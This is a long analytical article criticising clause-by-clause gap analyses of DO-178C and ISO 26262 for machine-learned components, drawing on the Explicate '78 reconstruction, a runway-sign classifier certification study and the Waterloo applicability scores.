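# Clause-by-clause gap analysis of safety standards for machine learning: criticisms of the method

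## What a clause-by-clause gap analysis is and how it is done

A clause-by-clause gap analysis compares a technology with a safety standard, one requirement at a time, to find which requirements the technology can meet, which it can meet only if they are altered, and which it cannot meet. Engineers in the aviation and car industries use it to judge whether machine-learned software can go into an aircraft or a vehicle. A clause is any one of the standard's numbered requirements, objectives or recommended techniques, and a verdict is an analyst's judgement on one clause.

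Such comparisons are needed because the standards are old. Committees wrote them for software that people design and code by hand, and machine learning produces software differently.

### Learned and programmed components

In ordinary software, a programmer reads a requirement, for example that a warning must sound below a certain altitude, and writes code that carries it out. Anyone who later doubts the warning can read that code. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) calls a component built this way a programmed component, even when a tool generates the code. Its counterpart consists of a trained model. A learned system is one in which such a model performs at least one function.

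To build a neural network that recognises airport signs in camera images, developers choose an architecture, an arrangement of simple arithmetic operations whose output depends on a large set of numbers called weights. They then collect images labelled with the correct answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match those answers as closely as it can. In service, the network applies the finished weights to new images. Nobody writes a rule for what a sign looks like. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a French group from the aerospace, rail and car industries, says that a learned component differs from a classical one in that its behaviour is determined by data rather than instructions.

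Several consequences matter for safety standards. The training set stands in for a specification, and it is always incomplete, since it holds only some of the situations the component will meet. A learned component will sometimes give a wrong answer even when its code contains no mistake, and developers can only estimate this error rate. Retraining, even on the same data, may produce quite different weights. Salay and colleagues add that for some functions, nobody could write a complete specification. "Identify pedestrians" is a clear enough requirement at a high level, but no list of rules defines exactly what a pedestrian looks like.

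Most published analyses cover only models whose weights stay fixed after delivery. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls these "learned" AI, as opposed to "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in operation.

### The two usual baselines

DO-178C is the main standard for software on board aircraft. RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe publish it jointly. According to *Explicate '78*, a NASA study of the standard (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), the first version appeared in 1982 and was completely rewritten in 1992. The present text, from 2011, only updates the 1992 version. The terms of reference for the 2011 revision referred to the "technology independent nature" of the standard's objectives, so in principle they should apply to any way of making software.

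The standard's clauses are objectives, short statements that the developer must show to be true. How many apply depends on the assurance level, a grade from A to E set by the worst effect a failure could have. Level A covers catastrophic failures, and Level E, which has no objectives, covers failures that don't affect safety. The level depends on what a system is used for, not on the technique behind it. For example, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, describe a neural network that identifies which lights are plugged into an aircraft's electronics. It falls under Level A when it serves the emergency lighting and under Level D when it serves the cabin lighting.

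Four objectives show the effect of the levels. They come from the standard's annex tables, as reproduced in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022). "Independent" means that someone other than the developer must do the check.

| Objective | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements are developed | yes | yes | yes | yes |
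| High-level requirements are accurate and consistent | independent | independent | yes | yes |
| Low-level requirements are developed | yes | yes | yes | no |
| High-level requirements are compatible with the target computer | yes | yes | no | no |

The objectives form a chain from system requirements to code. System requirements give the purpose of the software, high-level requirements define what it must do, and low-level requirements give enough detail for a programmer to write the code. Developers must record the links between neighbouring tiers in both directions. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) states the principle that every line of code traces to a requirement, and every requirement to code, so that nothing is missing or included without a reason. Engineers also write tests from the requirements, run them, and then measure structural coverage, which is how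 much of the code the tests have exercised. Code that no test has reached may point to a missing requirement or to a function that nobody intended.

ISO 26262 is the corresponding standard for the electronics and software of road vehicles, and its Part 6 covers software development. It follows the V model, in which engineers refine requirements down to single software units, then test those units and the progressively larger parts built from them. The standard's grades, called Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL), are in the reverse order of those in aviation, with A the lowest and D the highest. An analyst grades a hazard, and every safety requirement that addresses the hazard inherits that grade.

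Clauses in Part 6 usually name a technique, while clauses in DO-178C name a result. The first edition of Part 6 (2011) lists 75 techniques in tables, with a mark for each level: "++" for highly recommended, "+" for recommended, and "o" for no recommendation either way. For example, one error-handling technique, independent parallel redundancy (a second unit doing the same job separately), has an "o" at levels A and B, a "+" at C and a "++" at D. Whether a clause names a technique or a result matters for learned components, because a prescribed coding technique may not apply to them, whereas a prescribed result leaves room for a new way of reaching it.

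### Five steps, with one clause carried through them

No standard specifies how to do a gap analysis, but the published ones follow a common procedure. The analyst chooses a baseline standard, lists its clauses, judges whether each works for machine learning, proposes a substitute for any that doesn't, and summarizes the results. The study by Dmitriev and colleagues is a good example because it goes through DO-178C objective by objective. The requirement that code be traceable to requirements deserves particular attention.

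Dmitriev and colleagues use DO-178C as their baseline, together with its supplement on model-based development and the neighbouring standards for hardware and for whole systems. They limit the comparison to a deep neural network that developers train before delivery and do not change afterwards. The conventional software around the network stays under DO-178C. They choose Level D, the lowest level that has objectives, and much of the later analysis depends on this choice.

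To list the clauses, the analyst copies the standard's annex tables and removes the objectives that the chosen level does not require. For example, DO-178C has 43 verification objectives, and nine of them apply at Level D. It requires developers to trace code to low-level requirements at Level C but not at Level D, where they need not produce low-level requirements.

In their analysis of ISO 26262, Salay and colleagues sort clauses into three groups by whether they apply to machine learning. Some apply as written, often because they treat the component as a black box. For example, a tester can try extreme input values on a neural network as easily as on a program. Others apply if adapted. The rest do not apply. One example is a rule against using one variable name for two things, which has no counterpart in a trained model.

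Dmitriev and colleagues judge traceability "not achievable" for a learned model. The model's functional behaviour is in its weights, which are set by a training algorithm, and in practice nobody can say which weights carry out which function. The aim of the traceability clause still makes sense, since people would very much like to know why the network contains what it contains, but there is no means of achieving it. The rule about variable names fails for a different reason. The thing it regulates does not exist, so the developer loses little. An objective can also be inapplicable because the assurance level does not select it. A summary that lists all three cases as "does not apply" mixes harmless gaps with serious ones.

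**Proposing a substitute.** For the traceability clause the literature offers at least three.

Dmitriev and colleagues move training out of the software process. System engineers train the network and hand it over as the low-level requirements, much as aircraft makers already do with models in model-based development. The programmer then only has to turn the network's arithmetic into code, which is easy to trace to the model. But nobody can trace the model to the high-level requirements, so the gap in traceability has moved up one tier. This has no consequences at Level D, because the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply there.

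Luettig and colleagues derive requirements on data and performance from the high-level requirements, then treat the actual datasets as the low-level requirements. They concede that a gap remains between the requirements and the trained system's behavior.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a third version of traceability in its guidance. As *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes it, developers document every step from the raw data through the training runs to the delivered model, so that an auditor can reconstruct how a given version came about and look for the cause of an anomaly. This is useful and feasible, but it provides a history of the model, whereas the original clause called for a reason behind each part of it. All three substitutes keep the word "traceability", but each links different things.

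Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a developer who adopts their workflow can achieve all the applicable objectives at Level D with standard methods. A sequel on Level C, *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), reports on 23 objectives for a sign-recognition network. The developers met 14 directly, covered four by testing the model in place of the executable code, and justified five by architectural mitigation, which means designing the surrounding system to contain the network's errors. Those five therefore rest on an argument about the whole system, not on anything the developers showed about the network. The 23 leave out the objectives that already apply at Level D, those for writing and verifying source code, and those for planning, configuration management and quality assurance, which the study treats as unproblematic. A figure like 14 out of 23 therefore depends on which objectives the analyst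 chose to count.

### Why committees and regulators start from the old standards

In June 2019 EUROCAE set up WG-114, a working group on artificial intelligence that works jointly with committee G-34 of SAE International, the engineering standards body. According to EUROCAE's *New working group* (2019), its first task was a "statement of concerns" set against current industrial standards, due within six months. The document came out only on 30 April 2021, as AIR6988 at SAE and ER-022 at EUROCAE. According to SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), it reviews the software, hardware and system standards for compatibility with typical machine-learning development, then outlines what a new standard would need.

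EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021) gives the reason for working in this order. The committee had to learn "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used" before it could provide a means of compliance, meaning an accepted way of showing that a system satisfies the regulations. This wording assumes that existing standards fail and leaves only the details to be found. The conclusion matched that assumption. Warwick reported in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, for Aviation Week, that the existing standards are not adequate and the industry will have to develop new means of compliance.

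There are still sound practical reasons to start from existing standards. Aircraft cross borders, and Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that regulators recognise one another's approvals largely because of jointly written standards, of which DO-178C is the classic example. A new standard has to fit with the existing ones, so its writers need to know where those no longer work. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* makes it a principle that developers use existing requirements and methods "except where they are found to be inadequate", and it credits aviation's safety record to the discipline behind those methods. A clause-by-clause comparison is the obvious way to find the exceptions.

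Gap analyses are also done to save time. Dmitriev and colleagues wrote theirs to allow low-risk applications at once, without waiting years for a new standard. The FAA and Collins Aerospace have since agreed on a means of compliance for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, a Level D function. The joint committee used gap analysis to show that aviation needs a new standard, while Dmitriev and colleagues used it to show that developers can do without one at Level D.

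The new standard, ED-324 or ARP6983, was still a draft in late 2026. The version presented to the FAA in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only non-adaptive models trained by supervised learning, up to Level C. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists 31 December 2026 as the target date for publication. It also lists a gap analysis of reinforcement learning for mid-2027, with the committee's own ED-324 as the baseline.

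Three criticisms apply to all of this work. The first is that analysts wrongly use the old standard as the benchmark. Failing a clause matters only to the extent that meeting it made software safer, and a verdict of "not achievable" for traceability does not show that traceability made software safer. The second is that the method misses hazards at the level of the whole system. An analyst who works through clauses about requirements, code and tests will find gaps in those, but may never consider how a component that works as specified interacts with its users and surroundings. The third is that the method encourages checklist compliance, in which developers work to satisfy the list and stop judging the risk.

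## The old standard as the yardstick: unrecorded reasons and untested effect

An analyst who uses DO-178C as a benchmark for learned systems needs to know whether and how its clauses make programmed software safer. The analyst needs to know how because a developer who cannot meet a clause must know what a replacement has to achieve. Little is on record about either question. The main evidence comes from two NASA researchers, Michael Holloway and Patrick Graydon.

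### Rebuilding the argument behind DO-178C

In 2012 NASA and the FAA began a project, Explicate '78, to write down the assurance case implicit in DO-178C. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property. Its parts include premises, a conclusion and a warrant, which is Holloway and Graydon's term for an explanation of why the premises are enough to establish the conclusion. In their reconstruction most of the premises are the standard's own objectives, so the warrants should contain the rationale for those objectives.

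The researchers worked upwards from Level D to Level A and followed three rules. First, they kept to the standard's wording wherever they could and settled ambiguities with its official companion document, which contains 84 frequently asked questions, 21 discussion papers and a brief rationale. Second, they speculated as little as possible about reasons. Third, they finished rebuilding the argument before judging it. The FAA's former chief scientist for software reviewed early versions, and when the researchers presented the work at public meetings in 2014 and 2015, nobody strongly doubted that it was faithful to the standard.

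The main finding, that many of the standard's reasons are unrecorded, followed from the rule against speculation. At Level D, three objectives support the conclusion that the high-level requirements properly work out the system requirements: the high-level requirements must comply with the system requirements, be accurate and consistent, and trace back to the system requirements. Neither the standard nor its companion explains why these three are enough, so Holloway and Graydon wrote a warrant that merely asserts that they are. At Level C the standard adds three more objectives in support of the same conclusion, for example that the requirements must be verifiable, without explaining why Level C software needs them and Level D software does not. Much of the case relies on the same kind of warrant, though reasons do appear in a few places, such as for testing on the target computer.

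The committee tried to produce a full rationale, but according to Holloway and Graydon, its members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed and agreed little about why. They agreed least about why an objective applies at one level and not at another. Holloway and Graydon expected that if they had guessed at the reasons, every reader would have found something to dispute. They conclude that reasons are hard, and perhaps often impossible, to recover afterwards. They also suspect that the missing reasons help to explain why different assessors treat companies differently. Their account rests on experience of the committee's work, without a count of who held which view, but the thin official rationale is consistent with it.

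An earlier report on the project, Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*, makes a distinction that most gap analyses lack. Holloway provisionally sorted the 71 objectives that apply at Level A, judging that 21 belong to the main argument that the software is correct, 36 affect how much confidence anyone may have in that argument, and 14 only set the context. For example, testing every statement in a program gives people more reason to believe that it fulfils its requirements, though it could fulfil them even if the tests never reached some statements.

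In the final version, Holloway and Graydon put the objectives for low-level requirements on the confidence side, and several experts on the standard agreed. These objectives include the traceability clause that learned models fail at Level C and above. On this reading, a network whose weights nobody can trace may still be correct. Its developers have lost one reason to believe it is correct, but could in principle supply another. Readers can't tell from a bare "not achievable" which kind of loss has occurred.

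### Why a substitute needs the missing reason

DO-178B, the 1992 version of the standard, already let developers replace an objective's usual method with another, as long as the new method satisfied the objective's intent. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, points out that for most objectives the intent isn't written down. His example is a Level A clause on how thoroughly tests must exercise the branches in the code. Its obvious purpose is thorough testing, but because developers must derive those tests from the requirements, the clause also forces them to write very detailed requirements and exposes code that can never run. A substitute that delivered only thorough testing would lose the other two benefits, and nobody comparing it with the text of the clause would notice.

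Traceability for learned models has the same problem. The three substitutes described earlier link the code to the network's arithmetic, the datasets to the requirements, or the finished model to its training history. If the clause exists to expose functions that nobody asked for, all three fail because none shows what the weights do. If it exists to help engineers find what to recheck when a requirement changes, links from requirements to datasets are largely sufficient, because developers can find the affected images and retrain. If it exists to help investigators after an incident, a full training history is valuable. All three purposes are plausible, and an analyst who approves a substitute has chosen among them, usually without saying so.

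### Evidence that the standard works

The missing reasons would matter less if there were direct evidence that following the standard makes software safer, because developers could then keep doing what works without understanding it. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway report on a 2014 workshop about how to test such standards, including DO-178C and ISO 26262. They find little compelling evidence that the standards are effective overall. They think that anyone who accepts software because it conforms to an untested standard is running an experiment, and that the experiment is badly planned if nobody has decided what data to collect.

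In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, a paper for that workshop, Daniels (2014) notes that no public figures exist for the defect rate of Level A software, for the differences between levels, or for the effect of any single objective. He does cite Andy German, who analyzed software from the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft and found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between Level A and Level B. This is a weak test because the two levels require much the same work. By Rushby's count, DO-178B had 66 objectives at Level A and 65 at Level B. A comparison between Level A and Level D would reveal more. Daniels proposes taking an existing open-source program such as OpenSSL and having one team verify it to Level D while a second team verifies it to Level C, then B, then A. Comparing the number of defects found with the effort spent would show how much the extra objectives achieve.

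Graydon and Holloway give several reasons why aviation's excellent accident record, which defenders of the standard often cite, doesn't show that the standard works. Careful companies may both follow the standard and build safe software, in which case their care explains the safety. Different versions of the standard have been in force over the years, and some assessors are said to be lenient. A standard that suited older aircraft may also suit newer, more complex ones less well. The relevant accidents are so rare that even a long record may not reveal a problem.

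Arithmetic shows how serious this last difficulty is. Regulators want a catastrophic failure condition to be so unlikely that it should never occur during the combined life of all aircraft of one type. Engineers usually take this to mean a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour, and Rushby gives one derivation of the figure. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, there are 100 conditions, and each is allowed a probability of 1 / (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

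If bad software makes one of these conditions ten times as likely as the budget allows, the expected number of occurrences over the life of the whole fleet is 10⁷ × 10⁻⁸ = 0.1. About nine in ten such fleets would retire without a single occurrence, so their records would show no sign of the problem.

Real fleets are larger than this, and all aircraft types together have flown far more hours, so the record is some evidence about airborne software as a whole, but it cannot show what any one clause contributed. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, also start from the rarity of faults and failures in such software. They propose instead to test a theory that turns confidence that software is free of faults into a cautious prediction of how long it will run without failing.

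Pilots may also deserve some of the credit. Daniels recalls a Boeing 777 on which a unit supplying air and motion data failed and upset the aircraft in flight. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels worries that aviation has relied on its automation less than people think.

There is also no agreement on what it means for a standard to work. Graydon and Holloway collect four definitions, and a clause that a learned component cannot meet has a different meaning under each, as the right-hand column shows.

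| How the standard might work | What an unmet clause would then mean |
|---|---|
| It limits uncertainty about how the software behaves or affects safety | One filter for faults is missing, and uncertainty grows by an unknown amount |
| It makes particular mistakes less likely, or easier to catch | The loss matters only if training can produce the same mistake or a similar one |
| It teaches developers good practice, or keeps incompetent ones out | The loss may be small if equally competent people build the component |
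| It gives certifiers a means of demanding improvements | Certifiers have one ground fewer for refusing approval |

Under the second definition, some failed clauses are harmless. Graydon and Holloway give the example of a ban on most backward jumps in a program, which may have prevented errors in old assembly-language code but makes no sense for most modern programming languages. Under the third and fourth definitions, much of a standard's value lies outside the content of its individual clauses, so comparing clauses one by one will not reveal it.

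Graydon and Holloway also distinguish a standard's text from the standard as people apply it. A gap analysis uses the text, but the accident record comes from how experienced companies and regulators have applied it. They add that a technique may be effective only in combination with certain others, so the value of a set of techniques may differ from the sum of their individual values. An analyst could therefore judge every clause correctly and still misjudge the effect of replacing several at once.

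### The case for keeping the standard

Although Holloway is interested in the missing reasons, he considers the evidence for DO-178B's success "quite strong". When he wrote in 2013, no fatal accident on a commercial aircraft had been attributed to a software error. Daniels observed a year later that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that none had been destroyed in passenger service by a software failure. Software has also prevented accidents. Rushby credits terrain warning systems with largely eliminating crashes in which disoriented crews fly a sound aircraft into the ground. Such crashes once caused half of all aviation deaths.

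These statements predate the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Daniels had already noted that in most known incidents the software had met its requirements, but the requirements turned out to be unsafe. By his account, very few incidents came from software that failed to meet its requirements, which is the failure DO-178B aims to prevent. The standard therefore has a good record at its own task, which is narrower than ensuring safety.

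Rushby thinks the standard probably deserves some credit, because its objectives draw on experience, companies apply them diligently, and regulators monitor the work. But he also lists other possible causes, which might be absent elsewhere: investigators study every accident and incident, passenger aircraft resemble one another and change slowly, and few companies build their systems, most of them with a long history of safety-minded work. A start-up that applies the same clauses to a neural network has few of these advantages.

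A separate argument for the old baseline is that a new method for learned systems could begin with lower demands than the old standard, and nobody would have the experience to recognize it. Standards carry the accumulated experience of a whole industry, and Rushby describes them as a solid "floor", meaning that systems built to them are very likely to be adequately safe. Infrastructure and skills also grow up around standards, so a developer who instead writes a fresh safety argument for each system has much less collective support. Rushby mentions the British Nimrod military aircraft that crashed in 2006. It had its own safety case, which an independent review found worthless.

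Daniels treats the lack of evidence as a reason for caution. People who want to save money argue that some objectives are unnecessary, but if nobody knows why DO-178B works, they might remove the objective that matters most. Rushby makes a similar point in his slides, *Explaining Software Certification*, about changing certification or extending it to other fields such as cars.

This is a good argument against dropping a clause that a developer could meet. It is much less helpful for a clause that a learned component cannot meet, because keeping that clause bars the component from the aircraft. For critical functions, that may well be the right answer. Where it isn't, somebody has to propose a substitute, and the lack of a recorded reason for the original clause is a problem again.

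### The runway-sign classifier at Levels D and C

Dmitriev and colleagues want low-risk uses approved without waiting for a new standard, and they avoid much of this difficulty by choosing functions to which the troublesome clauses don't apply. They also work through a concrete system. That approach gets some support from Holloway and Graydon, who found that nobody can fully assess the argument in DO-178C in the abstract, because its strength depends on the requirements, test results and other details of a particular project.

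Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel's *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* uses a system that reads airport signs while an aircraft taxis as its test case. The paper describes three products that could share one neural network. The first reads signs aloud to a pilot, who can still see them, and falls under Level D. The second warns the crew about important signs such as "do not enter" and brakes the aircraft if they don't react. The crew can override it, so it falls under Level C. The third helps to steer an aircraft that taxis autonomously, so it falls under Level B or A.

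The study covers the first product. The network takes an image of 128 by 128 pixels, draws a box around each sign, and classes it as a mandatory instruction or as information. Ordinary text-recognition software then reads the words. The developers found no public collection of airport-sign images, so they made their own with a flight simulator and kept 500, 30% of them for testing. They added about 50 frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. They required the network to correctly detect more than 95% of the signs, a figure they chose arbitrarily. It scored above 99% on the simulated and real test images combined.

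The developers then checked the work against 11 development and verification objectives. They excluded three from the case study because learned and programmed software meet them in the same way, for example by testing on the target computer. Two others require the high-level requirements to comply with the system requirements and trace back to them. The written requirements meet both objectives automatically because a single set serves as both tiers. The developers also treated the training images as requirements and checked by peer review that the images met these two objectives. For the remaining objectives, they relied mainly on written requirements, peer review and tests.

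So the objectives are achievable, as Dmitriev and colleagues had argued, but achieving them proves less than one might expect. When the network did worse than hoped on the simulated test images, the developers studied its failures, corrected and enlarged the data, and tested again. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the final score an optimistic estimate of performance on new images. A machine-learning engineer would check early on whether the test data had stayed separate from development. None of the 11 objectives requires this check, because there was no reason to consider it when DO-178C was written.

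Level D also leaves out most of what makes learned components hard to certify. The next table lists some of the omitted clauses and, for those that apply at Level C, the answer from the follow-up study, *Runway Sign Classifier*. A derived requirement arises during design and has no source in the tier above.

| Clause | Applies from | Answer in the Level C study |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level requirements trace to high-level requirements | Level C | Architecture |
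| Derived low-level requirements go to the safety assessment | Level C | Architecture |
| Tests cover the low-level requirements | Level C | Architecture |
| Tests reach every statement in the code | Level C | Architecture |
| Low-level requirements are verifiable | Level B | Outside the study |
| Tests meet the strict branch criterion in Rushby's example | Level A | Outside the study |

"Architecture" here means a second network and a monitor that compares the two networks' outputs. A different person built the second network, using a different design, another programming language and images from another flight simulator. The monitor marks the result as invalid if the two outputs give different sign types or if their boxes overlap too little. Under aviation's rules for redundant systems, each network needs to meet only Level D for the whole system to count as Level C. The study's summary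 lists architecture as the justification for five objectives, but its detailed table does so for only the four shown here.

The scheme is reasonable, and aircraft makers have long used this kind of redundancy. It works to the extent that the two networks make different mistakes. The developers took many steps to make the networks different, but they didn't report how often both are wrong in the same way. They set the overlap threshold at 0.32 (on a scale where 1 means identical boxes) so that the system would give an answer more than 95% of the time. This limits how often the system gives no answer, but doesn't limit how often its answers are wrong. Both sets of training images also follow the same list of airports, weather conditions and distances, so a situation missing from the list is likely to be new to both networks.

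### How far the criticism reaches

At Level D the reply to the criticism is convincing. If the sign reader makes a mistake, the pilot can look out of the window, and the small possible harm is reason enough to ask for less evidence. Accepting a system like this doesn't require knowing exactly why the committee put traceability of low-level requirements at Level C. The reply gets weaker as the possible harm grows. The whole strategy depends on which clauses apply at which level, and the committee agreed least on the reasons for that part of DO-178C. At Level C, the hardest clauses already depend on an argument about redundancy. For Levels A and B, Dmitriev and colleagues offer ideas for future research.

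The track record doesn't automatically apply to learned components either. It comes from programmed software that met every objective for its level and was usually developed by experienced companies. Each clause that developers replace or justify in some other way makes a learned component less like that software. How much protection is lost is unknown, and counting satisfied clauses doesn't measure it.

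Despite this criticism, DO-178C is a reasonable place to start, because its clauses have a long history of use and a new list would have none. But the criticism does limit what the verdicts mean. "Does not apply" shows that a familiar source of confidence is missing, but not how much that source was worth. "Applies if adapted" means that a new version of the clause would serve the original's purpose, which readers can check only if the analyst states that purpose and how the new version serves it. The published analyses seldom do this, though a sentence or two per clause would often be enough.

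## Judging and counting clauses: two studies of ISO 26262

Two University of Waterloo studies quantified how well the first edition of ISO 26262 Part 6 applies to machine learning. The 2017 study by Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of the techniques it assessed don't apply. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, a longer 2018 report by Salay and Czarnecki, weights each method and calculates how much of the standard's verification and testing would remain usable. Both sets of figures depend heavily on what the analysts counted.

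### What the 40% refers to

Salay and colleagues started with the 75 techniques in Part 6. They assumed that engineers program the software architecture and use machine learning only inside single units, the smallest parts that a team develops and tests separately. That left 34 unit-level techniques, which they sorted into "Ok", "Adapt" and "N/A".

A few of the "Ok" techniques involve examining or changing the inside of the unit. In fault injection, for example, an engineer damages a component on purpose to see what happens, and can do this to a neural network by breaking links or changing weights at random. A walk-through, in which reviewers go through the code step by step, falls under "Adapt" because people can't read a network that way. The "N/A" group, about 40% of the 34 techniques (roughly 14), contains rules about code, such as the one on variable names.

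Counting only the techniques that the standard recommends, or only those it highly recommends, hardly changed that share. The "Ok" group varied more. Many highly recommended techniques carry over unchanged, but mostly at the lower safety levels, where the risk is lower.

*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) cites the study as showing that about 40% of "software safety methods" do not apply. It is easy to overlook that this figure covers only unit-level techniques. The other 41 techniques concern the architecture, which the study assumes to be ordinary code, so they still apply. A little under 20% of all 75 techniques are therefore inapplicable.

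Choosing between "Adapt" and "N/A" also depends on how broadly an analyst reads a clause. The rule on variable names falls under "N/A", but a broader rule that developers should make their work easy to understand would apply to a network too. Salay and colleagues published their row-by-row data, so others can check these choices, but they don't report asking a second person to classify the techniques independently.

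### A row in a table is not a requirement

Both studies count rows in the standard's tables, but the standard's rules often let a developer skip a row and still comply. The tables in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) have two kinds of row. Rows with plain numbers (1, 2, 3) all apply, though a developer may use another method after explaining why that method fulfils the requirement. Rows with letters (1a, 1b, 1c) are alternatives. The developer chooses and justifies an appropriate combination, which may include methods that aren't in the table.

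The error-handling table, for instance, has four rows, labelled 1a to 1d. A team that can't use one of them fails the requirement only if it can't put together an adequate combination from the other three and whatever else it can justify.

The number of failed rows therefore matters less than which tables they are in. One table lists five methods for unit testing: tests based on requirements, tests of interfaces, fault injection, tests of resource use, and a comparison between a design model and the code generated from it. Salay and Czarnecki rule out only the last of these for learned components, and the standard already marks it "if applicable", so a developer loses little. Another table lists ten design principles for source code, including limited use of pointers, no unconditional jumps and no recursion. Salay and Czarnecki judge all ten inapplicable, which leaves a developer with nothing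 to combine, a real gap that a percentage over all 34 rows doesn't show.

### A score for what remains usable

The 2018 report asks how much verification and testing is left when a component has one of two defects. One is the lack of a complete specification. The other is non-interpretability, meaning that people can't understand how the component reaches its outputs. For each defect, and for each safety level, the authors compute a score:

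S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Both sums run over every method m in a set M, and the symbols have these meanings:

- a is the safety level, from ASIL A to ASIL D.
- M is the set of all methods of one type, either verification or testing.
- C(m) is 1 if engineers can still use method m despite the defect, and 0 if they can't.
- R(m, a) is how strongly the standard recommends method m at level a: 1 for "recommended" and 2 for "highly recommended".

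A score of 1 means every recommended method still works, and 0 means none does. The study then averages the scores over the four levels, which differ very little.

| Component | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but interpretable | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Has a specification, but not interpretable | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The lack of a specification rules out about half of the testing methods and about half of the verification methods. A lack of interpretability barely affects testing, since a tester only needs inputs and outputs, but it rules out three quarters of the weighted verification methods. Many of those require someone to read the implementation or understand an analysis of it.

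A neural network that recognises pedestrians has both defects. The report gives no score for that case, but its published figures limit what the score could be. A method that works despite both defects must work despite each one alone, so the verification score can be at most 0.26. It could be zero, because the methods counted in the 0.50 may all differ from those counted in the 0.26. The testing score would lie between 0.49 and 0.52, provided that any method that works despite each defect separately also works despite both together. By this measure, assurance for such a network depends mainly on testing.

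### An invented example

Suppose a standard lists four verification methods at ASIL D, and a team wants to use them on a network nobody can interpret. The grades below are made up.

| Method | R(m, D) | C(m) | C(m) · R(m, D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspection | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Automated check of a stated property | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Translation into a form that existing tools can analyse | 1 | 1 | 1 |
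| Sum | 5 | | 2 |

The score is 2/5, or 0.40. If the committee had split inspection into two rows, one for data and one for decision logic, each with a grade of 2, the score would be 2/7, or 0.29. If it had merged walk-through and inspection into a single "manual review" row, also with a grade of 2, the score would be 2/4, or 0.50. The network and the team's ability to check it are the same in all three cases.

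The weights are open to the same objection. The standard uses only the marks "+" and "++", and counting the stronger "++" double was a choice made in the study. If "++" counted triple, the original four rows would give 2/6, or 0.33.

More importantly, the score does not measure risk. If two networks each had 20 dangerous faults, and the two usable methods found 19 of them in one network and five in the other, both networks would still score 0.40. The weights come from the committee's recommendations, so they would reflect risk only if the committee had graded each method by how much danger it removes. As with DO-178C, there is little evidence on whether the grades reflect this.

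The score also leaves out fault tolerance, the techniques that stop a faulty component from causing harm. Salay and Czarnecki measure verification and testing because they consider these the core of the standard. But they find that most of the fault-tolerance methods work about as well for learned components as for programmed ones, and they recommend these methods when it isn't possible to develop the component itself rigorously enough. The score therefore omits the part of the standard that developers would rely on most in those cases.

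Still, the score is only meant to show which defect damages which activity, and the gap between 0.26 and 0.97 is too wide to be an accident of how the committee divided its rows. The conclusion that verification depends on interpretability, while testing hardly does, is sound, though the second decimal place means very little. *Automotive safety and machine learning* (Henriksson, 2018) instead looks for the most critical gaps in the same standard and reports three adaptations the standard needs.

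### Why the totals are 75 and 83

The 2017 study counts 75 techniques and the 2018 report counts 83 methods, although both use the same edition. Neither explains the difference, but the 2017 study most likely left out the report's category of eight coding guidelines, which cover topics such as style guides and naming conventions. Without them, the report's total is 75 and its unit-level categories add up to 34, as in the 2017 study.

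This choice affects the headline figure. According to the 2018 report, none of the eight is directly relevant to a trained model. Adding all eight to the unit-level list as "N/A" would raise the inapplicable share from about 14 in 34 to 22 in 42, or 52%. Three of them, including the one on low complexity, could help make a model more interpretable. An analyst who counted those three as "Adapt" would get 19 in 42, or 45%.

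Merging rows has a larger effect. If the ten design principles for source code are all among the roughly 14 inapplicable techniques, as the later report's verdict suggests, they make up most of the gap. If the committee had written them as one row, the list would have had 25 techniques, about five of them inapplicable, and the headline figure would have been about 20%.

### Keeping machine learning inside components

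Both studies set aside end-to-end learning, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into driving commands, without separate parts for finding the lane or planning a path. Salay and colleagues recommend in the body of their paper that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end learning, but in the summary they recommend that it allow machine learning only at the component level.

Their stated reason is that end-to-end learning is incompatible with the standard's assumption of a stable hierarchy of components. A trained network may contain parts with distinct functions, but retraining it on slightly different data can rearrange them arbitrarily. The unit-level clauses then have no separate unit to apply to.

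If this argument is taken alone, its baseline determines its conclusion, because a mismatch between a technology and a standard is a reason to change one of them but doesn't show which. The restriction was also assumed when the techniques were classified, before they were counted, so the 40% describes learned components in software that already has the structure the standard expects. For an end-to-end system, many of the 41 architectural techniques would also be in doubt.

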